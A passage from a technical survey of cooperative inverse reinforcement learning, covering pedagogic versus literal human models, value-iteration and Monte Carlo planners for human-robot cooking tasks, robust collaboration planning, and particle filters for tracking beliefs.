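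In the kitchen example, starting from the literal human leads to the bad fixed point if the imagined literal robot always does what it thinks best. That robot would always chop spinach after a wait, so the human would gain nothing by waiting. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this by having the pedagogic human imagine a robot that also chooses by the Boltzmann rule. With a coefficient of 1, that robot would purée after a wait 42% of the time, which gives her a reason to wait if she wants soup and not to wait if she wants salad. A wait therefore raises the pragmatic robot's belief in soup to 0.67, and it purées. If the imagined robot's coefficient is 10, it purées only 3% of the time, her incentive nearly disappears, and a wait raises the belief only to 0.23. They show that in cases like this, her own β has to grow exponentially with the imagined robot's coefficient for the signal to stay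 clear.

With fully rational players, they prove that one round gives the best possible pair of policies if two conditions hold. Each goal must have actions that a pedagogic human would choose only for that goal, and she must give up nothing by choosing them. The last step of the meal meets both conditions, but the office-supplies game fails the second because the woman gave up 0.02 to make herself understood.

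### Success in ChefWorld

Fisac and colleagues compared their solution with IRL in the four-recipe version of ChefWorld, where the robot initially considers each recipe equally likely. The table shows how often the team cooked the right recipe.

| Simulated human | IRL | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

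At β = 1, the human's choices are too random for teaching to help much. At β = 2.5, the team does about as well as IRL does with a human who never makes a mistake, and at β = 5 it does far better.

These figures can't show which partner caused the improvement, because both change between the columns. In the IRL column both partners are literal, while in the other the human teaches and the robot assumes she is teaching. The robot also has exactly the right model of her in every case, whereas a real robot would not know whether the person was teaching.

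### If the robot misjudges whether she is teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that in any game where the human and the robot share a payoff, mistaking a literal human for a pedagogic one is at least as bad as the reverse.

Write U(H, R) for the team's expected payoff. H₀ is the literal human, and R₀, the literal robot, is the best partner for her. H₁, the pedagogic human, does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. R₁, the pragmatic robot, is the best partner for H₁. Then

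U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best partner for H₁, the second because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and the third because R₀ is the best partner for H₀. A literal robot with a pedagogic human comes second in this ranking, and a pragmatic robot with a literal human comes last. The proof only requires the pedagogic human to do no worse than if she had not tried to teach, so her teaching can be imperfect.

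If the human in the kitchen example wants soup one evening in five, the four payoffs are 0.99, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.60. The last payoff is low because a literal human who wants salad waits half the time, and when she waits, the pragmatic robot purées her tomatoes.

Which robot to build depends on how many people teach, as well as on the ranking. With these numbers, the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than about half of its users are pedagogic. That threshold would change with a different task or starting belief.

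Milli and Dragan then tested the two robots on demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people for a 2016 study. Participants moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, so a robot had to choose among eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own score. The second group also earned money for the score of another person, who would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid. This gave the second group a reason to teach, and they visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles more often than the first group did.

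As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot was less accurate with people who were not teaching than the literal robot was with people who were. With people who were teaching, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one. This difference was not statistically significant, but the theory predicts the opposite. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated humans who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic robot was more accurate.

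Part of the explanation seems to be that not everyone who tries to teach does so as the model expects. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the teaching group, while the literal model was the better fit for about 90% of the other group. In simulations of such a mixed population, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. This doesn't fully explain the result, because a pragmatic robot at 90% would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways they haven't identified, and that these departures are the better reason to prefer a literal robot.

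They also tried to improve the pragmatic robot by giving it a better model, in which a person mixes literal and pedagogic choices from step to step. The model predicted people's behaviour much better, but the robot became no more accurate at inferring their preferences. They point out that predicting actions and inferring preferences from them are different tasks. In the kitchen, a model could predict very well when the woman slices bread, which both recipes need, and still be wrong about what it means when she waits.

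The experiment is quite different from collaboration because people gave complete demonstrations to an imagined human learner, who never responded. A cook working with a robot can watch what the robot does after each clue and add another if it has misunderstood.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer the worry about pragmatic robots with a different argument, about how much control the person has. If the robot takes her to be literal, there is a limit to what one action can tell it, however rational it assumes she is. Suppose the action it sees is one of k equally good actions for her true goal θ̂ and one of m for the only alternative, θ′, with k no larger than m. Then its belief in her true goal can rise at most to

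m b_R(θ̂) / (m b_R(θ̂) + k b_R(θ′))

In the kitchen, waiting is the only good action for soup and one of two for salad, so k is 1 and m is 2. If the robot's belief in soup starts at 0.20, the limit is 0.4/1.2, or 0.33. Whenever that belief starts below one third, nothing the human does at this step can make the robot cook soup. In the paper's own example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. If a literal robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, the human can't stop it from building that shape, no matter where she puts her block.

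With a pragmatic robot, she can get the soup by waiting, even if she doesn't mean the wait as a signal. But a literal person who wants salad can no longer safely wait. The extra control is useful only to someone who knows how the robot will interpret her actions.

### Simulated humans of both kinds

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) varied the human and the robot separately, using the kitchen with sandwiches and tomato soup. A human can teach there by doing nothing. After the robot starts with the meat, a pedagogic human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, while one who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting wastes a turn, but bread and meat also go into the soup, so preparing either could mislead the robot.

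The main comparison used three ingredients and four recipes. The human was either pedagogic or literal, and either rational or noisy (choosing by the Boltzmann rule). The robot planned for one of these four types of human, which was not necessarily the correct one. The table shows how often the human and robot made the correct recipe.

| Actual human | Robot expects: pedagogic, rational | Pedagogic, noisy | Literal, rational | Literal, noisy | Average |
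|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Literal, rational | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Literal, noisy | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

In this kitchen, at least, most of the benefit of teaching comes from the human choosing clearer actions, rather than from the robot expecting them. When she teaches, a robot that expects a rational literal human does just as well as one that expects teaching. Malik and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the importance of pedagogic behaviour. The result doesn't hold for every task, since in the soup-and-salad episode she did the same things with both robots and only the pragmatic one understood.

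The bottom row is consistent with Milli and Dragan. With a noisy literal human, the robot that correctly expected one succeeded 48% of the time, and the two pragmatic robots succeeded 36% and 41% of the time. In the row above, a pragmatic robot was the best partner for a rational literal human, succeeding 74% of the time against 70% for the robot that correctly expected one. This apparent exception probably comes from chance or imperfect planning, because a robot that plans perfectly for the right type of human can't do worse on average than one that plans for the wrong type.

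Malik and colleagues repeated the comparison with more kinds of human, including some who made random mistakes at a fixed rate and some who got a reward of 0.25 for waiting, for its own sake. Because waiting is a signal in this game, a preference for it could seriously hurt performance, but the pedagogic humans still did much better than the literal ones.

### Twelve people in a virtual kitchen

Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study to start testing whether real people teach in this way. Twelve people worked with two virtual robots, a pragmatic one and a literal one using IRL. In each task the robot moved first, and each partner could prepare one ingredient per step for two steps, so the person could not finish the recipe alone. The number of possible recipes ranged from two to five, and each person did one task for each number of recipes with each robot.

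Over all the tasks, the pragmatic robot made the right recipe more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The robots did about equally well with two, three or four possible recipes, and the pragmatic robot did significantly better with five. This makes sense, because when there are few recipes, even a careless clue may rule out all the wrong ones. The significant result comes from twelve attempts with each robot.

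Ten of the twelve participants preferred the pragmatic robot, nine found it easier to work with, and it got higher ratings for fluency, trust and capability. However, the researchers had told them in advance which robot was a "student" that expected them to teach it and which was an "observer" that did not. This may have influenced the ratings. It also removed the uncertainty that Milli and Dragan worry about, since participants knew which kind of robot they had and could adapt to it.

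Many participants said they had behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she picked ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible, whichever robot she was working with. If that is typical, people may teach without being asked, which would favour the pragmatic robot. But self-reports are weak evidence of what people did, and this was an unusual group. Ten of the twelve were men, ten had a technical background, and all were between 18 and 25.

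Malik and colleagues claim strong evidence that the pragmatic approach works better in practice, but that claim is too strong for a study they also call very preliminary. They planned a larger study with longer tasks and physical robots. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method in 2026 using only simulated people.

### What she has to know about the robot

To choose an action based on what it will teach the robot, the human has to know what the robot already believes. Fisac and colleagues assume that the human can work this out, and they treat the human's errors as noise.

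Shafto and colleagues make their teacher's choices probabilistic for a similar reason. Always picking the single best example is ideal only if the teacher knows exactly how the learner thinks. A teacher who might be slightly wrong about the learner does better to spread her choices over all the examples that would work well.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, give this some mathematical support. They show that when a teacher and learner reason to a fixed point, small differences between their assumptions about each other change their behaviour only slightly. In their simulations, these partners also coped better with such differences than partners who stopped after one step of reasoning. But the more strongly each partner favours the best option, the more a difference harms their performance, and if they always choose it, their policies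 may not match at all.

The last step of the meal shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the woman wants salad and thinks the robot gives soup a probability of only 0.001. She expects that even if the robot took waiting as a sign that she wanted soup, its probability for soup would rise only to 0.13 and it would still chop the spinach. She therefore thinks waiting is harmless and does it half the time. But the robot actually gives soup a probability of 0.20, so when she waits, that probability rises to 0.97 and the robot purées the tomatoes.

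In the robot's model, someone who wants salad waits by mistake only seven times in a thousand. Lowering β would raise that rate, but β would have to be 0 to match how often she really waits, and then the robot would learn nothing from her actions.

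## Planning by dynamic programming over beliefs

The last step of the meal is small enough to solve by comparing the options directly. A whole meal has too many possible action sequences for that, so planners use dynamic programming, which solves the last step first and then works backwards.

Suppose for now that the robot knows the woman wants soup. With one turn left, it goes through the 18 states of the kitchen and finds the action with the highest immediate reward in each. If the bread is toasted and the tomatoes are chopped, that action is puréeing, and the state is worth 1. With two turns left, it goes through the states again, adding the discounted value of the next state to each action's immediate reward. If the tomatoes are chopped but the bread is only sliced, toasting has no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 1, so with γ = 0.9 toasting is worth 0.9. This step, which computes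 a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, is the Bellman update, or backup. Value iteration repeats it for each earlier turn.

### Adding the robot's belief

If the robot doesn't know the recipe, its best action depends on its belief as well as on the food. With two recipes, the belief is a single number, the probability of soup. That number can take any value between 0 and 1, so the robot can't go through every case as it did with the 18 states.

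Value iteration for POMDPs, which Malik and colleagues trace to work by Edward Sondik in 1971, gets round this by evaluating plans. A conditional plan specifies an action for now and a further plan for each thing the robot might see next, such as "toast the bread, then purée the tomatoes if she waits, or leave them alone if she chops spinach". For each plan, the robot works out the expected reward if she wants soup and the expected reward if she wants salad. These numbers make up the plan's α-vector. If the robot's belief in soup is b, the plan is worth

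b × α(soup) + (1 − b) × α(salad)

which is a straight line when plotted against b. The best plan at any belief is the one whose line is highest there, and the robot can discard any plan whose line is never highest.

Discarding plans is essential because their number grows very fast. If the robot has three actions and three possible observations, there are 3 plans for the last turn, 3 × 3³ = 81 for the last two turns, and 3 × 81³, or about 1.6 million, for the last three.

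### One backup by hand

In the last step of the meal, the woman chops spinach or waits, and then the robot makes the last move. As before, her β is 5, the robot gives soup a probability of 0.20, and there is no discounting.

Planning starts with the robot's last move. If the human has waited, puréeing is worth 1 if she wants soup and 0 if she wants salad, while chopping spinach is worth 0 for soup and 1 for salad. Doing nothing is worth 0 either way, so the robot discards it. If she has added spinach, the robot should leave the food alone, which is worth 0 if she wants soup and 1 if she wants salad.

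That leaves two plans to compare at her move, puréeing after a wait and chopping spinach after a wait. Their values depend on how often she waits. A literal human waits 99.3% of the time if she wants soup and half the time if she wants salad, which gives:

| Robot's plan | Value if soup | Value if salad | Value at a belief of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purée after a wait | 0.993 × 1 + 0.007 × 0 = 0.993 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.60 |
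| Chop spinach after a wait | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

The robot should plan to chop spinach, and should plan to purée only if its belief is above about 0.335, where the two lines cross. The calculation doesn't use Bayes' rule explicitly because each plan already specifies what the robot will do after each thing it might learn.

This backup treats the human's choice probabilities as fixed, which is correct for a literal human. A pedagogic human's choices depend on the robot's plan, so the planner can't set their probabilities in advance. Researchers have dealt with this in three ways, each building on the one before.

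### Planning for both players at once

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who plans for both players before the game starts. The coordinator doesn't know which recipe the woman wants, so it gives her a decision rule that names an action for each recipe, such as "wait if you want soup, chop spinach if you want salad". She follows the rule for her own recipe, and the coordinator learns from what she does. The coordinator is a single decision-maker facing a hidden state, so its problem is a POMDP.

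Games in which several players hold private information are usually much harder to solve than CIRL, and general methods for them can take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because the only private information is the woman's fixed preference, θ. The hidden states of the POMDP are the pairs of kitchen state and recipe, so the two-recipe ChefWorld has 18 × 2 = 36 of them.

The difficulty is the number of decision rules. With |A_H| actions for the human and |Θ| recipes, there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules, and the coordinator can pair each one with any of the robot's actions, which gives

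|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

options at every turn. If each partner has three actions and there are six recipes, that makes 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 options, although the robot itself has only three actions. Each additional recipe triples the total.

The coordinator also has to rely on the woman to follow her rule without mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person this way, but suggest the solution may help train people to be better teachers.

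To avoid solving the POMDP, the paper's own experiments computed only a good demonstration for a robot that uses IRL. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid, and then the robot continued alone from a random position. The human chose a route by balancing the reward along the way against how well the route showed the robot which places to visit later. Over 500 random reward functions, robots that saw these routes lost less reward through misunderstanding the human than robots that saw expert routes. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of error. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, and one that expects perfection predicts the same route for many different preferences, so the human can't show it which of them she has.

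### When the belief update depends on the plan

Fisac and colleagues drop the coordinator and have the woman choose by the Boltzmann rule. Their Bellman equation is the third circular equation in the account of teaching. A planner for an ordinary POMDP can work out in advance how each observation will change the belief, but theirs can't, because the update rule depends on the values the planner is still computing.

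The planner works backwards, so it has to resolve this circularity for only one turn at a time. At each turn, it already has the Q-values for the next turn at every belief. It then only has to find a fixed point, where the human's choice probabilities at this turn are consistent with the beliefs that follow from them. The plan also accounts for how the robot's actions will affect what it learns later.

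In the two-recipe game, Fisac and colleagues solved the equation on a grid of beliefs. This quickly becomes impractical with more recipes, because a grid with steps of 0.01 has 101 points for two recipes, 176,851 for four and nearly 97 million for six. For the four-recipe games they adapted POMDP value iteration instead. They point out that the problem remains hard even with a POMDP-like equation, since POMDPs belong to a class of problems (PSPACE-complete) for which no efficient general method is known. They hoped the equation would let them use the many approximate methods that already exist for large POMDPs.

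### Working out her response inside the backup

Malik and colleagues removed both the decision rules and the circularity by using the fact that a conditional plan already specifies what the robot will do after each of the woman's actions. She knows the recipe and can see the kitchen, so once the plan is fixed, she knows everything that matters to her choice. The planner can therefore calculate her Q-values from α-vectors it already has.

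Write σ for the robot's plan, a_R for its first action, and σ′ for the plan that σ prescribes after she does a_H. The state s now includes the recipe. Then

Q_H(s, a_H; σ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) α(s′; σ′)

α(s; σ) = R(s) + γ max Q_H(s, a_H; σ)

where the sum runs over possible next states and the maximum over her actions. The second equation is the modified Bellman update. It has the same form as the ordinary one, except that the planner works out her action for each plan.

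Consider the last step of the meal, and suppose first that the human is perfectly rational. If the robot plans to purée after a wait, she waits if she wants soup and chops spinach if she wants salad, so the plan is worth 1 under both recipes. The plan to chop spinach is still worth 0 if she wants soup and 1 if she wants salad, so puréeing after a wait is at least as good as chopping spinach at every belief.

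Malik and colleagues prove that the modified update always finds an optimal pair of policies. Once the robot's plan is fixed, the human's choice of action if she wants soup doesn't restrict her choice if she wants salad, so the planner can build the best decision rule by choosing the best action for each recipe separately. Because the two partners share a reward, what is best for her is also best for the team, and none of the discarded rules could have done better. This reasoning fails if she doesn't know her own preference, because she can't match her action to it.

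Without the decision rules, the planner searches only over the robot's own actions, which leaves 3 options instead of 2,187 in the six-recipe example. By a second theorem, this reduces the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|, which is 729 in the example.

To allow for mistakes, Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over her possible choices:

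α(s; σ) = R(s) + γ Σ P(a_H | Q_H) Q_H(s, a_H; σ)

With β = 5, the plan to purée after a wait is now worth 0.993 under both recipes. Chopping spinach is worth 0.80 when the robot's belief in soup is 0.20. The robot should prefer spinach only if that belief is below 0.007, compared with 0.335 for the literal human.

In this update, the plan itself fixes the robot's response to a wait, so the planner can calculate the human's choices without first calculating the robot's later belief. This avoids the circularity in Fisac and colleagues' equation. The planner uses the robot's belief only to compare complete plans. In this example, that comparison also rules out the bad fixed point, where the robot chops spinach after a wait, because that plan is worth less. But comparing plans doesn't determine which of several equally good conventions to use, such as the two ways of matching red and blue buttons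 to objects.

The planner can model the human's choices with any rule that depends only on her Q-values, such as Boltzmann or ε-greedy choice. Some of the biases that Chan and colleagues modelled are harder to include. For example, someone who treats likely outcomes as certain misjudges the Q-values themselves, so the planner would need to store her estimates of the values as well as the true ones.

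The update assumes that the human knows what the robot will do after each of her possible actions, even when she chooses the wrong one.

### How much time it saves

Malik and colleagues timed both methods in the kitchen with sandwiches and soups. This kitchen had two ingredients, so each partner had three actions, including waiting.

| Possible recipes | Standard value iteration | Modified update |
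|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

On a computer with 16 GB of memory, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster with three recipes. This exceeds the theorem's factor of 27 because that factor applies to a single step, and unnecessary options in one step multiply in the next. The coordinator has 81 options at each turn (27 times the robot's three actions), which makes 81 × 81³, or about 43 million, possible plans for two turns before any are discarded.

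Adding ingredients increases computation more than adding recipes does, even with the modified update. A recipe adds entries to each α-vector, but an ingredient adds an action for both partners, and therefore also an observation, because the robot observes the woman's actions. Going from two ingredients to three raises the number of possible three-turn plans, before any are discarded, from 1.6 million to about 4.4 trillion. In the experiments, the modified update took five seconds with three ingredients, while the standard method hadn't finished after two hours.

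### Approximate planners

For larger games, Malik and colleagues adapted two existing approximate methods. Point-based value iteration keeps plans that are best at a chosen set of beliefs, and ignores the beliefs in between. It adds to the set by simulating the game forwards and keeping new beliefs that are far from those it already has. Malik and colleagues prove that, with their update, the error in the value is at most

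(R_max − R_min) ε_B / (1 − γ)²

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards, and ε_B is the greatest distance from any belief the robot could reach to the nearest one in the set. (The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the differences in their probabilities.) The guarantee is weak unless the set is dense. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 100 ε_B, so an error below 0.1 requires about 1,000 evenly spaced beliefs for just two recipes.

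In practice, far less precision can be enough. Both versions of the point-based method had an hour per game. With three or four ingredients, both reached the highest possible value, 0.9025. The modified version also reached 0.9025 with five, six and seven ingredients, but the standard version found nothing of any value with five. In a separate comparison with four recipes, the modified version reached 0.68 and the standard version 0.45.

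The second method, Monte Carlo tree search, plans by simulating many games. Each simulation starts by drawing a recipe at random from the robot's belief. The planner then picks robot actions that have done well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and records the reward at the end. In Malik and colleagues' version, the simulated woman also chooses according to running estimates of her Q-values, which the planner keeps separately for each recipe. These estimates are poor at first, so she behaves unrealistically, but they improve as simulations accumulate. Malik and colleagues prove that, with enough exploration, the estimated values converge to the correct ones, and that after N visits to a point in the game the remaining bias is on the order of log(N)/N.

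They compared their version with the standard one and with a method for teams whose members can see each other's actions. With 30,000 simulations and two recipes, only theirs solved the games with six and seven ingredients. With four recipes and four ingredients, it reached an average value of 0.63, compared with 0.43 and 0.51, though results varied a lot between runs. The largest kitchen they solved had about 10 billion states. In a different game, in which a scientist and a Mars rover collect rocks of unknown value, the other two methods ran out of memory once the rover could take more than one step at a time. Theirs took under two hours when each partner could take two steps at a time.

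A guarantee that holds in the limit gives little assurance that any one plan is good. Malik and colleagues therefore limited the tasks in their pilot study with people to two steps. Longer tasks would have required tree search, and they couldn't be sure that its plans would be equally good from one run to the next.

### Larger games since 2018

These were small problems, and planners have since taken on much larger ones. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw and colleagues, describes earlier work on assistance games as limited to about ten or fewer possible preferences, small grid worlds and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible preferences. The modified Bellman update can't help directly at that scale because, although it removes the decision rules, each α-vector still needs an entry for every preference. A planner has to use structure in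 the preferences instead, so that it can learn about parts of a goal without listing every complete goal. *AssistanceZero* uses structured preferences and draws on methods that other researchers developed for solving large games.

Lin and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate Q-values directly from the belief. The human chooses among nine subtasks and moves on to another after finishing one, so the robot has to infer an intention that keeps changing. The belief consists of 22 numbers: the positions of both partners, which subtasks are finished, and the probability that the human is working on each subtask. They train the network entirely in simulation before the robot meets anyone, and the robot then needs one pass through it to choose an action. The simulated human plans as if acting alone, so it does not choose actions to teach the robot.

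In tests by Lin and colleagues, their agent scored 775.2, and the best of three simpler planners scored 768.5. One of the simpler planners treated the most likely subtask as if it were certain. Each step deducts 2 points and a finished subtask adds 100, so the difference is worth about three steps. Even with no information about the human's intentions, the agent scored 773.4, which was better than any of the simpler planners achieved with perfect information. Knowing the true intention at every step raised its score only to 776.1. The agent's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from better long-term planning, and the task is a poor test of how well a robot infers intentions because they affect the score so little.

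In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026), the robot instead knows the goal but not what its partner can do. If the woman never chops anything, she may want a dish without spinach, or she may be unable to use the knife. After each task, the robot computes joint plans for different sets of abilities she might have and compares these plans with what happened. It then plans the next task for both partners, but carries out only its own part.

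The test used 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The players often departed from the single plan the robot computed for them. Estimates of their abilities improved substantially when the robot compared their behaviour with a varied set of plans instead. The same problem affects any planner that models the human as following the one course of action it ranks best.

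### Planning for people who may not follow the plan

*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) aims for a robot plan that works with many kinds of human behaviour. The problem is circular, because the robot's plan depends on what the human will do, which depends on what the human expects of the robot. The method first computes a value for each pair of human and robot actions as if the human controlled both partners and saw everything that either of them sees. It then turns these values into choice probabilities with a softmax rule, whose temperature T is the inverse of β, and keeps only the human's part. This models a human who expects sensible help but doesn't know exactly what the robot will do.

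The method builds a model for each possible preference and combines them. The combined model treats the human as part of the robot's environment, with a hidden preference and varied behaviour, so an ordinary POMDP solver can find the robot's best plan.

In a test by You et al., a human and a robot had to repair two devices on a grid of 12 cells, and the robot had to service a third. For each repair, the human had to fetch a part, and then both had to work on the device at the same time. The human might prefer to start with the left or the right device. The researchers measured how often each robot completed the job, first with simulated humans and then with ten people who each played eight rounds with three of the robots.

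| Robot's plan | Simulated humans | Ten people | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the human in advance | 0% | not tested | not reported |
| Best response to one exact pattern of behaviour for each preference | 3% | not tested | not reported |
| Robust, T = 0 | 14% | 16% | 2 minutes |
| Robust, T = 0.3 | 79% | 81% | 38 minutes |
| Robust, T = 0.5 | 87% | 75% | 108 minutes |

The first row shows what can happen to a coordinated plan when the human hasn't agreed to it. The simulated humans were a demanding test because they behaved quite erratically. They also gave the last robot an advantage, since You and colleagues generated them with the same method at T = 0.5. The results with people are more informative. A common mistake was forgetting to fetch a part. When the player went back for it, the T = 0 robot had no plan for this and got stuck, while the other two usually recovered.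 None of the ten people chose the T = 0 robot as the most comfortable to work with. The gap between 81% and 75% is about five rounds out of 80, so it is weak evidence that T = 0.3 describes people better.

The drawback is computing time, most of which goes into building the human models. The task was also small, with only two possible preferences, and the number of states grows with the square of the number of cells.

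### Different beliefs from the same evidence

A person may also refuse to go along with the robot. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) studies teams, called centaurs, in which an AI proposes each action and a human either allows it or overrides it and takes a penalty. The human in the model assumes that the AI will agree with her from the next step onwards. She overrides a proposal if she expects to lose more value by accepting it than the penalty would take away. The AI has to learn the size of her penalty, and how she evaluates outcomes, from what she allows.

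In one simulation, the human wants to go to a vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop, where she would give in to temptation and regret it. When overriding the AI driver takes little effort, she always takes over and stops for a doughnut. When it takes a lot of effort, she lets the AI drive past. When it takes a moderate amount, the AI first tries the shortest route and she overrides it. The AI then learns to take a route two steps longer that keeps her away from the shop, and she allows this because avoiding the delay isn't worth the effort of taking over.

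In that simulation, both partners can see the whole situation. If part of it is hidden, they can reach different beliefs from the same evidence, which Çelikok and colleagues call the belief alignment problem. Their example uses a rover that must collect good rocks and avoid bad ones. The AI knows that the rover's sensor works well from a distance, but the human thinks it is unreliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI thinks the sensor is right 95% of the time and the human thinks it is right 55% of the time. Starting from even odds, one good reading raises the AI's belief that the rock is good to 0.95, but the human's only to 0.55. She would need 15 good readings in a row to reach 0.95. Meanwhile, she may keep refusing to let the rover pick up the rock, and collecting all those readings could take longer than driving to every rock.

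Çelikok and colleagues derive a bound on the expected gap between the two beliefs after each step. Random changes in the world tend to shrink the gap, because they make old information less relevant for both partners. Informative observations can shrink it too, depending on how wrong the human is about the sensor. The quality of a rock never changes, so only measurements can shrink the gap in beliefs about it, and measurements take time. The researchers present this analysis as preliminary, and their experiments don't test it.

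Their belief alignment problem is about what each partner believes about the rocks. In the kitchen, the woman already knows the recipe, but her estimate of the robot's belief, b_H(b_R), can similarly differ from its actual belief, b_R, even though both partners see every action. In the earlier example, her waiting raises the robot's belief in soup from 0.20 to 0.63 if the robot assumes β = 5. If she thinks it assumes β = 0.5, she will estimate its belief at 0.24 and may use her next turn to give a clue it no longer needs. The recipe doesn't change during the meal, so only further evidence will correct her estimate. Malik and colleagues' planner can't represent this mistake, because it calculates her choices from the robot's actual plan.

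## Tracking beliefs with particle filters

If the woman can be wrong about the robot's belief, the model has to represent what she thinks that belief might be. With two recipes, the robot's belief is a single number, such as its probability for soup. She may not know whether that number is nearer 0.2 or 0.6, so the model needs a probability distribution over all the values from 0 to 1. With ten recipes, it needs a distribution over all the ways of dividing a probability of 1 among ten dishes.

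In principle she can still use Bayes' rule. After her own action, she moves each possible value of b_R to where that action would have pushed it. After the robot's action, she gives more weight to the values that would have led the robot to act that way. But the resulting distribution usually has no simple formula, and it gets more complicated every turn. Storing it on a grid works for two recipes, but with more recipes the grid soon becomes too large, as in planning.

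A particle filter stores the distribution as a limited number of guesses, called particles, and keeps more of them where the probability is high. In PFHDP, each particle is one guess at b_R, and Li and colleagues use 100 particles. Other researchers use particles to represent the human's goal, or her own mistaken belief about the world.

### Sample, predict, weight, resample

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, explain the method with a game in which an agent faces two doors. One hides a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs the agent 100. Each turn, the agent can open a door or pay 1 to listen for a growl, which seems to come from the correct side 85% of the time. At first it considers the tiger equally likely to be behind either door. With 100 particles, the filter works like this:

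1. **Sample.** Draw the particles from the starting belief. About 50 place the tiger on the left and 50 on the right.
2. **Predict.** Move each particle forward one turn, according to how the world changes. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so these particles stay as they are.
3. **Weight.** The agent hears a growl from the left. Each particle gets a weight equal to the probability of that growl if the particle were correct, which is 0.85 for the left and 0.15 for the right.
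4. **Resample.** Draw 100 new particles from the old ones, with chances proportional to the weights. About 85 of them now place the tiger on the left.

The filter repeats the last three steps every turn. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, 0.85. The filter's answer is only approximate, because its draws are random. If a quantity lies between 0 and 1, its average over 100 independent particles is within 0.14 of the correct value at least 95% of the time, by the inequality that Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz use for their error bounds. Halving that margin takes four times as many particles.

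### How resampling loses guesses

Without resampling, a few particles would have almost all the weight after several turns. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of particles when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single particle has all the weight (*A critical analysis of resampling strategies for the regularized particle filter*, 2017). In the tiger game, one growl reduces it from 100 to 67.

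Resampling makes the weights equal again by copying heavy particles and dropping light ones. The copies are identical, so the filter has fewer distinct guesses. A guess that looks poor after one turn may be right, but once the filter drops it, resampling can't bring it back. *Fighting Sample Degeneracy and Impoverishment in Particle Filters* (2013) describes this as a trade-off between focus and diversity. *Online state and parameter estimation in Dynamic Generalised Linear Models* (2016) mentions the remedy of resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a set fraction of the number of particles. If that fraction were one half, a single growl would not trigger resampling.

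The simplest way to choose the new particles is to make 100 independent draws, but *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that this can lose a particle with a fairly high weight by chance. A particle with a weight of 0.03 gets three copies on average, but about 5% of the time it gets none.

PFHDP uses systematic resampling, which needs only one random number. Picture the weights laid end to end along a line from 0 to 1, so that a particle with a weight of 0.03 covers a stretch of length 0.03. The filter picks a random number u between 0 and 1/N, where N is the number of particles, and marks the points

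u, u + 1/N, u + 2/N, …, u + (N − 1)/N

Each point adds one copy of the particle whose stretch it lands in. With 100 points, a stretch of length 0.03 always contains three. With N points, a particle with weight w gets N × w copies, rounded up or down.

Systematic resampling prevents accidental losses, but it doesn't create new guesses. This matters most when the unknown quantity never changes. *Parameter Learning and Change Detection Using a Particle Filter With Accelerated Adaptation* (2018) shows that resampling then keeps concentrating the particles on the same points, and gives an example in which only four distinct values remain. The usual solution is to add randomness to the prediction step. *Simulating Crowds in Real Time with Agent-Based Modelling and a Particle Filter* (2019) uses systematic resampling and adds a little random noise to every particle each turn.

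### When particles are possible goals

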